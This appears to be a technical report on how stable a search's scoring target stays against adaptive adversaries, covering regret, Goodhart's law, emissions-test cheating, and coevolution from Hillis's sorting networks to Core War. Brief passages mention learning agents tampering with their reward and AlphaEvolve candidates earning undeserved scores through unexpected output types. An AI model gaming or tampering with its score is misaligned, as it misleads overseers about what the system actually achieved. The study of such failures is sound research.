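# Fitness functions against an adaptive adversary: when a scoring target stays stable

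## What a stable score is, and how an adversary can disturb it

A fitness function is a rule that gives a number to each candidate solution in a search, so that the search can keep the better candidates and build new ones from them. The term comes from genetic algorithms, which are computer programs that imitate natural selection. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) describes the usual steps. The program generates a random population, computes the fitness of each candidate, selects parents, recombines and mutates them into a new generation, and repeats until it reaches an objective or runs out of iterations. The criterion of fitness is implicit in nature, where organisms either reproduce or fail to, but in most genetic algorithms a person has to write it down. Other fields call the resulting number a reward or an objective value,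 and this report calls all of them scores.

Genetic algorithms belong to a wider family, black-box optimisation, in which the method has no access to the problem's data and learns only by evaluating candidates. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, sets out how theorists measure the difficulty of such problems. The method submits a candidate $x$, receives $f(x)$, uses everything it has seen so far to decide where to look next, and stops when it hits an optimum. For a class $F$ of problems, the black-box complexity (or query complexity) is

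$$\inf_A \sup_{f \in F} E[T(A, f)],$$

where $T(A, f)$ is the number of evaluations algorithm $A$ makes up to its first optimal candidate. In words: the expected cost of the best algorithm on the worst problem in the class. The formula already contains a weak sort of opponent, because a hostile person might as well have picked $f$. But that person picks once, before the search begins, and the same $f$ then determines the answer to every query.

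Automated program repair is a good example. A programmer has a buggy program and a test suite, which is a list of inputs with the correct output for each, and the program fails at least one test. A search method mutates the program and runs the variants against the suite until one passes every test. *Invalidator* (2023) lists genetic programming, in which the candidates are themselves programs, as one of several methods for doing this. Each variant is a candidate, each entry in the suite is a test case, and the number of tests a variant passes can serve as its score. The programmer wants a program that gives the right output on every input, including inputs nobody wrote a test for, but the search has no access to this true criterion.

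A natural safeguard is to prevent the search from changing the scoring code. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and an evaluator scores the results, works this way. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the evaluator as deterministic code, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) adds that the system cannot modify it. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to a problem in algebraic geometry, likewise keeps the simulation and scoring fixed while a single block of code evolves. The resulting target is stable in one sense, which requires some vocabulary from game theory to explain.

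### Games, guarantees and regret

Suppose a company can run spam filter A or spam filter B, and a spammer can send text or images. The payoff function $g(x, y)$ gives the share of spam that filter $x$ catches when the spammer sends $y$ (the numbers are invented):

| | Text spam | Image spam |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 80% | 20% |
| Filter B | 40% | 60% |

In a zero-sum game, one side loses whatever the other gains, so the spammer's payoff here is $-g$. A best response is the choice with the highest payoff against a given choice by the opponent. The spammer's best response to filter A is images, the company's best response to images is filter B, the spammer's best response to B is text, and the company's best response to text is A, so the cycle repeats endlessly.

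The maximin value is the best result the company can guarantee. Filter A catches at least 20% of spam and filter B at least 40%, so the maximin value with a single filter is 40%. The company can raise this guarantee by randomising. If it sends a random quarter of its mail through A and the rest through B, it expects to catch 50% of text spam and 50% of image spam. A spammer who sends equal amounts of text and image spam limits both filters to 50%. These two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides' best guarantees are always equal in finite zero-sum games if the players may randomise.

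Commitment means announcing a strategy first and having to keep to it while the opponent responds. A company that commits to filter B alone will catch 40%, because the spammer will send text. Announcing the mixture does not lower the catch rate, as long as the spammer cannot see which filter will check a particular message.

A search method that works on such a table also needs a solution concept, a rule for which candidates count as solutions. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) lists several, including the best worst case, the highest expected payoff and Nash equilibrium. The choice matters even in this small game. If the company must pick one filter, B has the best worst case. But if it expects nine in ten spam messages to be text, A has the higher expected payoff, 74% to B's 42%.

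When the game repeats, performance is usually measured by regret. In each round the player picks an action and suffers a loss. Regret is the player's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If a company let through 60 spam messages and the best single filter, B, would have let through 50, the company's regret is 10. This measure makes sense against an oblivious adversary, who fixes the losses for every action and round in advance, so each round's loss depends only on the action in that round. An adaptive adversary can make the loss depend on all the player's earlier actions too. What filter B would have let through is then ambiguous, because the spammer would have sent different messages if the company had used B throughout.

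*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an example in which the ambiguity matters. Every action has a loss of 0 in the first round. In each later round, the adversary assigns every action a loss of 1 if the player's first action was one particular action, and 0 otherwise. All actions have the same loss within any round, so ordinary regret is zero. Yet a player who started with that action loses 1 in every later round, and a different first action would have avoided the entire loss. The paper therefore defines policy regret, which compares the player's loss with the loss that would have followed if the adversary had reacted to the alternative sequence of actions. Every algorithm must choose a first action, so for every algorithm there is an adaptive adversary that makes its policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

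### Three things "stable" can mean

"The target is stable" might mean that the payoff function does not change over time, that the ranking of candidates does not depend on the opponent, or that the score stays informative about the true criterion as the search raises it. Any one of these properties can fail while the other two hold.

In the spam example, only the independence of the ranking fails. The table is the same every day, and the share of spam caught is exactly what the company cares about. But A is better against text and B is better against images, so which filter ranks higher depends on the spam they face. This problem is common in coevolution, where candidates and test cases both evolve and each gets its score from the other. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that two candidates that met different opponents are hard to compare, and that a candidate's score may change when it meets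 new ones. Rankings can also be circular, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X.

AlphaEvolve is an example of a payoff function changing while the other conditions hold. In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each candidate is a program that searches for a mathematical construction within a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its score depends on how far it improves the best construction found so far. A program that would have made a large improvement early in the run may add nothing later, although nobody has changed the evaluator's code. The ranking doesn't depend on an opponent, since there is none, and the score remains informative because it still reflects the quality of an actual mathematical object.

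This payoff function looks variable only because it has a hidden second input, the best construction so far. Once that input is written in, the function is fixed. The same is true of many other scores that seem to change. If $y$ includes whatever changed, $g(x, y)$ is fixed again. This helps less when nobody can say in advance what $y$ might be, and it doesn't help at all if the designer cannot observe $y$.

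Program repair is a case where only informativeness fails. The test suite does not change and nobody is working against the programmer, but a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) collects earlier measurements of how often this happened: 73% to 81% of patches on two benchmarks of C programs, and 92% to 98% for three repair techniques in another study. Those tools are old, so the rates should not be read as current, but the cause remains because a finite list of tests leaves most behaviour unspecified. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) evaluated automatically generated tests on 224 bugs and found that they could change which patch was produced but were not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones. AlphaEvolve has the same weakness even though its evaluator is locked. Bäuerle and colleagues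 describe candidates that get an undeserved high score by returning an unexpected type of data.

### Goodhart's law, with and without an opponent

Goodhart's law describes how a score becomes less informative under pressure. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen, and the first three need no opponent. In the regressional variant, the score is the true value plus an error, so the candidates with the highest scores also tend to have errors in their favour. In the extremal variant, the score tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design tolerance. In the causal variant, the regulator's own action changes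 the relationship between the score and the goal. For example, someone who uses a wind-speed model to site windmills, and builds a great many of them, slows the wind that the model was meant to predict.

How much harm selection does depends on the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the score as $M = G + \xi$, with $G$ the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy, and ask what happens to $G$ among candidates whose score exceeds a threshold $m$ as $m$ rises. If $G$ and $\xi$ are normally distributed with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and $a > b$, the expected goal grows roughly as

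$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m.$$

With $a = 4$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$ that is $0.8m$. The goal keeps rising, though more slowly than the score, even as the correlation between them among the surviving candidates falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign. They also construct a case in which $\xi$ has a heavy tail (very large values are not so rare) and tends to be large where $G$ is small. There the expected goal falls towards zero as the threshold rises, so harder selection gives worse candidates. A score can therefore still be informative, in the sense that selecting on it improves the goal, after the correlation vanishes. Whether it is depends on the tails and on how the error relates to the goal.

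Both calculations treat the discrepancy as a draw from a fixed distribution. In the adversarial variant, someone with other goals can shape it. Manheim and Garrabrant offer a small model of this, which can be illustrated by a ministry that funds projects by measured benefit, which is true benefit plus an error $X$. A contractor decides which projects reach the ministry, screening them by its own profit multiplied by $X$. If the errors average zero and are independent of profit, this product is uncorrelated with profit over all projects. But the ministry then picks projects with high measured benefit, which tend to have a large positive $X$, and among those a high product means a high profit. Together, the two selections favor projects that are profitable for the contractor, even though nobody has falsified a measurement.

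Incentives can also disturb a score. Once a regulator pays agents according to a measure, they try to raise the measure itself. The standard illustration is a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras.

Manheim and Garrabrant's adversary works through the same regressional, extremal and causal effects as before, so the adversarial variant is not really a fourth mechanism. But an adversary can make past evidence less reliable. A regulator who measures the relationship between score and goal before announcing the score measures it before anyone has a reason to change it. Agents can also disturb that relationship unintentionally. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which extends the scheme to several agents, allows for agents who cause such failures by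 accident as well as agents who exploit them.

### What an adversary can change, and what it learns

*Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) describes a 2006 scheme that separates attacks on a system's training data from attacks at test time. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For judging a score's stability, it is more useful to classify adversaries by which part of the scoring they can reach. An adversary may choose the test case, alter the input to a test that the designer has announced (falsification), or alter the score itself (tampering). *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes falsification from tampering for software agents that learn from a numerical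 reward, which can interfere with either the reward function's input or the function itself.

In a simplified vehicle emissions test, a regulator compares cars by the grams of pollutant they emit per kilometre over a set driving cycle in a laboratory. The true criterion is what the cars emit on the road, and the manufacturer is the adversary.

Suppose first that the rules approve several cycles and let each manufacturer choose one. Every reading is honest and the formula is the same for all. But one car may look best in stop-start city driving and another on a steady motorway, so the ranking now depends on who picked the cycle. (A rival firm with the right to pick would choose the worst cycle for the car, which is the maximin case.)

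With a single announced cycle, the manufacturer can instead write software that recognises the cycle and runs the exhaust treatment at full strength until the cycle ends. The analyser still correctly measures what leaves the pipe, the payoff function has not changed, and all cars face the same test, but the score no longer indicates what the car emits on the road. Tampering would mean recalibrating the analyser or editing the figure in the report. The number would then stop being informative because the rule that turns exhaust into a number had changed.

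Adversaries also differ in what they learn from earlier rounds. A manufacturer who designs a car once, from the published rules, is oblivious. One who studies each year's results and adjusts the design is adaptive. Either can do any of the things just described. Adapting doesn't require cheating. Engineers can work out over several years which seconds of the cycle affect the score most, and tune the engine for those seconds.

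Arora and colleagues show how regret guarantees also depend on the length of the adversary's memory. They measure memory in rounds, from zero for an oblivious adversary to infinite for an unrestricted adaptive one, and *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) uses the same scale. If the adversary reacts only to the player's last $m$ actions, the player can repeat each action for a block of more than $m$ rounds and give an ordinary learning algorithm the block's average loss as if it came from a single round. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the adversary responds as if the player had always played that action. An ordinary regret bound of order $T^q$ over $T$ rounds then becomes a policy regret bound of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$. For the basic problem with a finite set of actions, the bound is $T^{2/3}$, compared with about $\sqrt{T}$ for ordinary regret. Learning is slower, but the shortfall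 per round still shrinks to zero. No algorithm has such a guarantee against an adversary with unlimited memory.

No single theory covers an adversary with all of these powers. Game theory covers opponents who choose the test cases or respond to an announced strategy, and economists have studied how to design tests whose inputs people can falsify at a cost. Statisticians and computer scientists have separate theories for scores that change the population they measure, tests that a search uses repeatedly, and rewards that someone has corrupted. Each theory has to assume that some part of the scoring stays fixed to prove its results, and that part is not the same in every theory.

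## When the adversary chooses the test cases

An adversary who can choose the test case and do nothing else has no influence on the payoff function $g(x, y)$. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of tests, a cautious designer can score each candidate by its result against the test that is worst for it:

$$f(x) = \min_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} g(x, y).$$

The highest value of $f$ is the maximin value. For the two spam filters in the previous section, $f$ is 20% for filter A and 40% for filter B.

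This target is stable because $f$ depends only on $g$ and the set of tests, and neither changes during the search. So $f(x)$ has the same value at the end of the search as at the beginning, whichever opponents came up along the way. An adversary that adapts can't change this value, because $f$ is already defined by the worst possible choice of test.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that the set of tests is complete and that the designer wants the best worst case. It also has little practical use unless someone can compute the minimum.

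### A game where scores move and the target doesn't

Lehre's BILINEAR game is small enough to work through by hand. Lehre (2024), in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation*, introduced it as a simple problem on which to prove theorems about coevolution. Candidates and tests are both strings of $n$ bits, and only the number of 1s in each string matters. Writing $|x|$ and $|y|$ for those numbers, the payoff is

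$$g(x, y) = |y|(|x| - \beta n) - \alpha n |x|,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are parameters between 0 and 1. With $n = 10$, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.6$ this becomes

$$g(x, y) = |y|(|x| - 6) - 4|x|.$$

Tests with three 1s and tests with eight 1s rank the candidates in opposite orders. Against tests with three 1s, the payoff is $-|x| - 18$, so each extra 1 in the candidate lowers the payoff by one point and the best candidate has none. Against tests with eight 1s, the payoff is $4|x| - 48$, so each extra 1 raises the payoff by four points and the best candidate has ten.

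The formula for $f(x)$ depends on the sign of $|x| - 6$. If a candidate has fewer than six 1s, every 1 in the test lowers the payoff, so the worst test has ten of them and $f(x) = 10(|x| - 6) - 4|x| = 6|x| - 60$. If it has more than six, every 1 in the test raises the payoff, so the worst test has none and $f(x) = -4|x|$. If it has exactly six, every test gives the same payoff.

| 1s in the candidate | Payoff against three 1s | Payoff against eight 1s | Worst case $f$ |
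|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −18 | −48 | −60 |
| 3 | −21 | −36 | −42 |
| 6 | −24 | −24 | −24 |
| 8 | −26 | −16 | −32 |
| 10 | −28 | −8 | −40 |

The maximin choice is therefore six 1s, with a guaranteed payoff of −24, and no change in the opponents can alter that.

(The closed form that Lehre prints for candidates with at most $\beta n$ 1s, $|x|(1 - \alpha n) - \beta n$, does not match the definition. It is the payoff against a test with a single 1, when the worst test has $n$ of them. With the numbers above it would make a candidate with no 1s the best choice. The correct expression is $n(1 - \alpha)|x| - \beta n^2$, and Lehre's conclusion that $f$ peaks at $|x| = \beta n$ follows from it.)

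The maximin candidate is not the outright winner against any test. Candidates with no 1s score best against tests with fewer than four 1s, candidates with ten 1s score best against tests with more than four, and every candidate scores −24 against tests with exactly four. A search that keeps only the current winner will therefore tend to discard the maximin solution.

### Incomplete tests and uncomputed minimums

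Suppose spammers invent a third kind of message, of which filter A catches 30% and filter B catches 10%. The old entries in the table stay the same, and the worst case for A is still 20%, but the worst case for B falls from 40% to 10%, so A is now the maximin choice. Adding tests can never raise $f$, but it can lower $f$ by different amounts for different candidates. A designer could make $f$ fixed again by defining $\mathcal{Y}$ as every message anyone could ever send, but then $f$ would be impossible to evaluate.

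A complete list of tests may also be too long to try. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits and more than $10^{30}$ strings of a hundred. BILINEAR has a shortcut because only the count of 1s matters, but a search that can only submit pairs and see the results can't use it. If the search tries a sample of tests and takes the minimum, the result is either correct or too high, and it is most likely to be too high for candidates whose weaknesses show up in few tests. Selecting on the sampled minimum therefore favours candidates whose worst test the sample missed. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, with error in only one direction.

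Lehre points out that evaluating $f$ accurately means solving a minimisation problem for each candidate. The common approach is therefore to search on both sides at once, changing $x$ to raise $g$ and changing $y$ to lower it. Competitive coevolution does this with two populations, using the test population as a running estimate of the worst case. Lehre proves that the method can take polynomial or exponential time depending on the setting.

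The method still needs some way to compare what it has found without computing $f$. Lehre uses a dominance relation between pairs. The pair $(x_1, y_1)$ dominates $(x_2, y_2)$ if

$$g(x_1, y_2) \geq g(x_1, y_1) \geq g(x_2, y_1).$$

The right-hand inequality means that $x_1$ does at least as well as $x_2$ against the test $y_1$. The left-hand one means that $y_1$ is at least as hard on $x_1$ as $y_2$ is. Lehre proves that this relation is intransitive, even though it seems like a sensible definition of progress. In his construction with $n = 10$, if we write each pair as the number of 1s in the candidate and then in the test, (7, 2) dominates (8, 5), which dominates (5, 6), which dominates (4, 3), which dominates (7, 2). A search that moves to a dominating pair at each step can therefore return to its starting pair after four steps.

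Some methods vary the scoring rule as well. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz, 2019) evolved 500 solutions alongside 150 objective functions, each a pair of weights for combining two goals. A solution received the highest score that any of the 150 gave it, whereas maximin would have used the lowest. The objective functions were scored on how much they differed from one another, so making solutions fail did not raise their scores. The scoring rule in this system does change, and even if the weights were counted as part of $y$, the designer would still have to decide which weights matter.

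### Choosing a solution concept

As the spam filters showed, a fixed payoff table doesn't determine which candidate is best. A table with four candidates and two tests separates more of the solution concepts (the numbers are again invented):

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| S | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A designer who averages over the tests chooses P. One who wants the best worst case from a single candidate chooses R.

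If the designer may randomise, an equal mixture of P and Q has an expected payoff of 4 against either test, which beats R's 3. An adversary who uses Test 1 40% of the time and Test 2 60% of the time can hold every candidate's expected payoff to 4 or less. These two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium in which the designer never chooses R. This doesn't help a factory that makes a single chip, because it has to settle on one design.

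Under Pareto dominance, one candidate beats another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. Both P and R dominate S. None of P, Q and R dominates another, so all three survive and the designer must choose among them. The set of survivors tends to grow with the number of tests, since a candidate only has to beat each rival on one test to survive.

These concepts also differ in stability. The average depends on how common each test is. If Test 2 makes up 80% of the tests, Q averages 5 and P only 3, so the winner changes. In a coevolving population those proportions shift in every generation, so a candidate's average over its current opponents keeps changing even though the entries in the table stay the same. The worst case and Pareto dominance depend only on which tests exist.

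In BILINEAR, too, the best average and the best guarantee belong to different candidates. A random ten-bit test has five 1s on average, so a candidate's average payoff is $|x| - 30$. The candidate with the best average has ten 1s, but its worst-case payoff is −40. Maximin and Nash give the same solution in this game because neither side can gain by changing its choice when the candidate has six 1s and the test has four.

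### Hillis's sorting networks

The classic success of coevolution is the design of sorting networks, a problem where the set of tests is complete. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort every possible list of a given length with as few comparisons as possible. For 16 numbers, the record fell from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 63 in 1964, and then to 62 and 60 in 1969. It was still 60 when W. Daniel Hillis (1990) tried to evolve such networks in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*.

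A network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort any sequence, so $2^{16}$, or 65,536, tests are enough to show whether a 16-input network is correct. If $g$ is 1 when the network sorts the input and 0 when it fails, then $f$ is 1 for correct networks and 0 for all others. This defines success correctly but gives a search almost no guidance, because a network that fails on one input gets the same score as one that fails on thousands. Hillis instead scored networks by the percentage of inputs they sorted, estimated from a random sample.

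Hillis ran populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. The networks occupied a grid and bred with near neighbours, and the program discarded the worse half each generation. The encoding allowed 60 to 120 exchanges. Hillis gave every network the same first 32, a pattern that most of the best networks known share. The best result had 65 exchanges, which only matched the record from 1962.

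Hillis identified two reasons. The population got stuck on reasonable solutions that it could not improve without first making them worse. Also, after a few generations nearly all viable networks passed most of the tests, so the tests were little help in telling which network was better.

He then added a second population of "parasites", each a group of 10 to 20 test inputs at one point on the grid. A parasite's score was the number of its inputs that the network at the same point failed to sort, and the network's score depended on sorting them. When a flawed kind of network became common, parasites that exposed its flaw also spread, which stopped that kind from taking over. With fixed criteria, the runs tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while the coevolving runs were still changing after tens of thousands. The best network they produced had 61 exchanges, one more than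 the record.

An improvement from 65 to 61 is large for this problem, but it's hard to know how much of it came from the parasites. Hillis compared the best result from each set-up without saying how many runs he made or how much they varied. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, criticises the paper for lacking proper measurements. The coevolving runs could also go on longer, because each generation needed fewer tests and took less computing time. Hillis mentions trying test cases that varied over time or across the grid without evolving, but he gives no results for them, so the paper doesn't separate the benefit of an opponent from the benefit of merely changing the tests.

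### How coevolution fails, and what people do about it

Anyone can test a finished sorting network on all 65,536 inputs without using the parasites it evolved against. Most games have no such independent check, so the scores within a run can be badly misleading.

#### Cycling

Suppose each side in BILINEAR moves in turn to its best response. Candidates with ten 1s score 0 against tests with ten 1s. The tests switch to no 1s, and the candidates' score drops to −40. The candidates switch to no 1s and get back to 0. The tests return to ten 1s, and the score drops to −60. The candidates return to ten 1s, and the cycle repeats. Each move improves the score of the side that makes it, but the candidates' worst case alternates between −40 and −60, and the search never stops at −24.

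In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) study this problem. They distinguish a player's perceived performance, which depends on its current opponents, from its performance on an external measure, and they also consider strategies that vary along more than one dimension. They report that these features alone can cause oscillation and failure, even in simple simulations.

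Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress (doing better against current opponents) from historical progress (doing better against earlier ones) and global progress (doing better against new ones). They reviewed the competitive experiments done up to that time and found no evidence of long-term global progress. Most often, the populations cycled, abandoning and rediscovering much the same strategies.

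A graph of scores over time can't reveal such a cycle, because the opponents change from one generation to the next. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who studied simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed matching the best individual of each generation, after a run, against the best opponents from earlier generations. In the BILINEAR cycle, candidates with no 1s would score −60 against the old tests on which their predecessors scored 0, so the decline would be obvious. Casas describes a fuller version by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who evolved predator and prey robots in 1998 and matched the champions of every generation against those of all generations. Nolfi and Floreano concluded that competitive coevolution does not guarantee continuous improvement.

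#### Forgetting and overspecialisation

O'Reilly and colleagues define forgetting as the loss, through evolution, of an ability to beat some opponent. Once candidates learn to pass a test, the test stops earning points and disappears from its population. Mutations that damage the ability to pass it then no longer lower the candidates' scores, so these mutations accumulate. When the test reappears, the candidates fail it. A related problem is overspecialisation, where a candidate learns to beat some opponents and neglects the others.

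The usual remedy for both cycling and forgetting is an archive of past opponents. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew's version, the hall of fame, keeps the best test from each generation and scores candidates against the stored tests as well as the current ones. In BILINEAR, the archive needs only two tests, one with no 1s and one with ten. The lower of a candidate's two scores is exactly $f$, so the search can settle on six 1s.

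But the archive works there only with the right solution concept. If the search averages the two scores, it gets $|x| - 30$ and ends up with ten 1s. An archive of the right opponents does not help a designer who wants a guarantee unless the search rewards that guarantee.

Archives also have a drawback. Casas reports that Nolfi and Floreano worried that as a hall of fame grows, candidates face less pressure to deal with their current opponents and more to deal with old ones. That may be fine in a closed game, but it is worse when the old opponents have gone for good, as with attacks on software that nobody runs any more.

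Rosin and Belew also introduced competitive fitness sharing, which protects rare abilities. Each test is worth a fixed number of points, divided equally among the candidates that pass it. Suppose each test is worth one point, nine candidates pass tests 1 and 2, and a tenth passes only test 3. If the search counts passes, the nine score 2 each and the tenth scores 1, so the tenth probably dies out, and the search loses the only candidate that passes test 3. Under sharing, each of the nine gets two ninths of a point and the tenth gets a whole point. Their third technique, shared sampling, reduces the number of matches by choosing a small group of strong opponents with complementary strengths.

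#### Disengagement

If every candidate passes all its tests, or every candidate fails them, all the scores are equal and selection can't favor any candidate over another. Both populations then drift at random. Hillis's first experiment was approaching the first case, since almost every network passed its tests. The second case, in which every candidate fails, is more likely when one side can improve faster than the other.

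*Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) offers a remedy based on the observation that natural parasites don't always do as much harm as they can. It reduces the virulence of the tests, so that a test no longer gets the highest score for defeating every candidate it meets. Tests that defeat only some candidates can then survive, and the search can use them to identify the better candidates. The paper reports benefits in a simple model, and its results on sorting networks suggest that the method can help in practice. The method is in some tension with maximin, because a designer needs the most damaging test to find the worst-case score, but a search may need less damaging tests to make progress towards it.

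#### Mediocre stability

Two populations can also regularly find ways to beat each other while both stay mediocre. Their scores rise and fall, but performance on any outside measure stays flat. Casas calls this mediocre objective stasis. The BILINEAR cycle is an example, since it continues forever without improving on a worst case of −40.

Fixed reference opponents can reveal the problem. In 2001 work that Casas reviews, Jason Noble and Richard Watson wrote several fixed strategies for Texas Hold'em poker and added them to the evolving players' opponents. The strategies were not especially good, but because they stayed the same, results against them could be compared across generations.

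Noble and Watson also used Pareto selection, treating each opponent as a separate dimension of performance. A player survives if it alone can beat a certain opponent, even if its average is poor. Their method outperformed an ordinary genetic algorithm, though Casas does not consider the results remarkable. As with P, Q and R above, keeping every undominated player preserves useful abilities but doesn't combine them into a single good player.

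A Nash memory stores a mixture of strategies and the probability of using each. In the four-candidate table, a memory holding P and Q in equal shares guarantees an expected score of 4. Candidate R would add nothing to it, since R scores only 3 on either test. A new candidate that scored 5 on both would replace the whole mixture. The memory's guarantee against known tests does not depend on how common each test is, so it does not fall when a different kind of test becomes more common.

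Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a method from multi-agent learning, works on a similar principle. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi et al., 2026) explains that PSRO trains an approximate best response to a mixture of existing strategies, adds it to the collection, and computes a Nash equilibrium over the enlarged collection to get the next mixture. This requires a table of results for every pairing of stored strategies. The equilibrium covers only the strategies found so far, so an undiscovered attack can still break it.

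### Cyber agents and Core War

Two recent studies compare a search against fixed opponents with a search against changing ones, and at first sight they point in opposite directions.

In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025), Hemberg, Liu and colleagues evolved teams of attackers ("red") and defenders ("blue") in a simulated computer network. Blue loses points when ordinary users cannot do their work, and red gains them, so the best possible score for blue is 0. In some runs one team evolved against an opponent that followed fixed rules, and in others both teams evolved. The researchers tried several ways of representing and mutating the agents, including one in which a language model rewrote the agents' code.

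When both sides evolved together, their scores consistently peaked lower and fluctuated more than those of a team that evolved alone, which held its high scores for longer. The program carried the best team forward from each generation, but that team's score could still fall in the next one because its opponents had changed.

A team facing opponents that are learning to beat it should score lower even if it is better at defending a network, so a lower score does not show that coevolution produced worse agents. Even some randomly generated blue teams got the perfect score of 0 against the fixed attacker, so that attacker was too weak to separate good defenders from very good ones. A fair comparison of the two methods would require testing both kinds of team against opponents that neither had met. Hemberg and colleagues list the lack of such a test among the study's limitations.

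The runs were also small, with populations of 10, simulations of 75 steps and six trials for each set-up. Every red team played every blue team, so the number of matches grew with the square of the population size. Each coevolving team's score was its average result, which can change simply because the mix of opponents changes, as the table of P and Q showed.

Kumar and colleagues, at MIT and Sakana AI, did test their candidates on new opponents. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the warriors and proposed mutations. At each time step the surviving warriors split a fixed score, so a warrior gained both by staying alive and by eliminating others.

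In the first experiment, the search ran separately against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 96.3% of them, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But the average evolved warrior could win or draw against only 27.9% of them. The search had produced many specialists, each fitted to the opponent it was scored against.

In the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran the search in rounds, starting from 96 different human-written warriors. Each round evolved a new warrior against the champions of previous rounds, which stayed unchanged. To measure general ability, they tested champions against 317 human-written warriors they hadn't trained on and recorded the share each champion beat or drew with. This share rose over the rounds. One of the better warriors beat 80.1% and beat or drew with 84.5%.

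Kumar and colleagues also varied how many past champions each round used. Using the last ten instead of only the latest reduced the number of circular rankings among three warriors by 77%. This is good evidence that an archive reduces cycling, but weaker evidence that general ability depends on an archive, because general ability rose at every history length, even with only the latest champion. A changing opponent may be enough to discourage narrow specialists, even if the champions still cycle.

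With the full history, each new champion makes up a smaller part of the opposition, so the score changes less and less. Nolfi and Floreano saw this effect as a weakness of the hall of fame. For Kumar and colleagues, it partly explains why the champions' behaviour settled down within each run. Across the 96 runs, champions with different starting points also became more alike in their results against human warriors, which the researchers had less reason to expect, though the champions' code remained as varied. This trend was weak and appeared only when they pooled many runs.

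General ability was averaged over 317 opponents, none of which could respond to the new warriors. Its increase is global progress in Simione and Nolfi's sense, which their review had not found in earlier experiments, but it is not a maximin guarantee. The warrior with 84.5% still loses to about one in six of the human programs, and an opponent who chooses the test can pick one of those every time.

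## How many evaluations search needs against an opposing population

Coevolution avoids computing the worst case of every candidate, but it still has to evaluate $g(x, y)$ many times. Runtime analysis bounds how many evaluations a given algorithm makes on a given problem before it first finds a solution. Query complexity, as before, is the number of evaluations the best algorithm needs on the worst problem in a class. If an algorithm solves every problem in the class within some number of evaluations, the query complexity is at most that number. A lower bound on query complexity applies to every possible algorithm.

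Both kinds of bound describe growth with the problem size $n$, which is often the number of bits in a candidate. $O(n^2)$ means at most a constant times $n^2$ once $n$ is large, $\Omega(n^2)$ means at least a constant times $n^2$, and $\Theta(n^2)$ means both. The most important distinction is between polynomial and exponential growth. At $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

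The analyst also has to decide what counts as a solution. Lehre uses a set of target pairs and stops counting evaluations once one population contains one half of a pair and the other population contains the other half. The count stops even if the algorithm has not yet matched the two against each other, and the algorithm gets no signal that it has found a solution.

### PDCoEA on BILINEAR

Lehre's bound for BILINEAR, the bit-counting game described above, was the first runtime bound for competitive coevolution. His algorithm, PDCoEA (short for pairwise dominance coevolutionary algorithm), starts with $\lambda$ random candidates and $\lambda$ random tests. It produces each new candidate and test in three steps:

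1. Draw two candidates and two tests at random, and form two pairs.
2. Keep the first pair if it dominates the second. Otherwise keep the second.
3. Copy the pair into the next generation, flipping each bit with probability $\chi/n$.

In the earlier ten-bit game, the pair (7, 2) dominates (8, 5), so PDCoEA keeps (7, 2) whichever pair is drawn first. When neither pair dominates the other, the outcome depends only on the order in which they are drawn. Each comparison uses three payoffs and requires no worst-case calculation.

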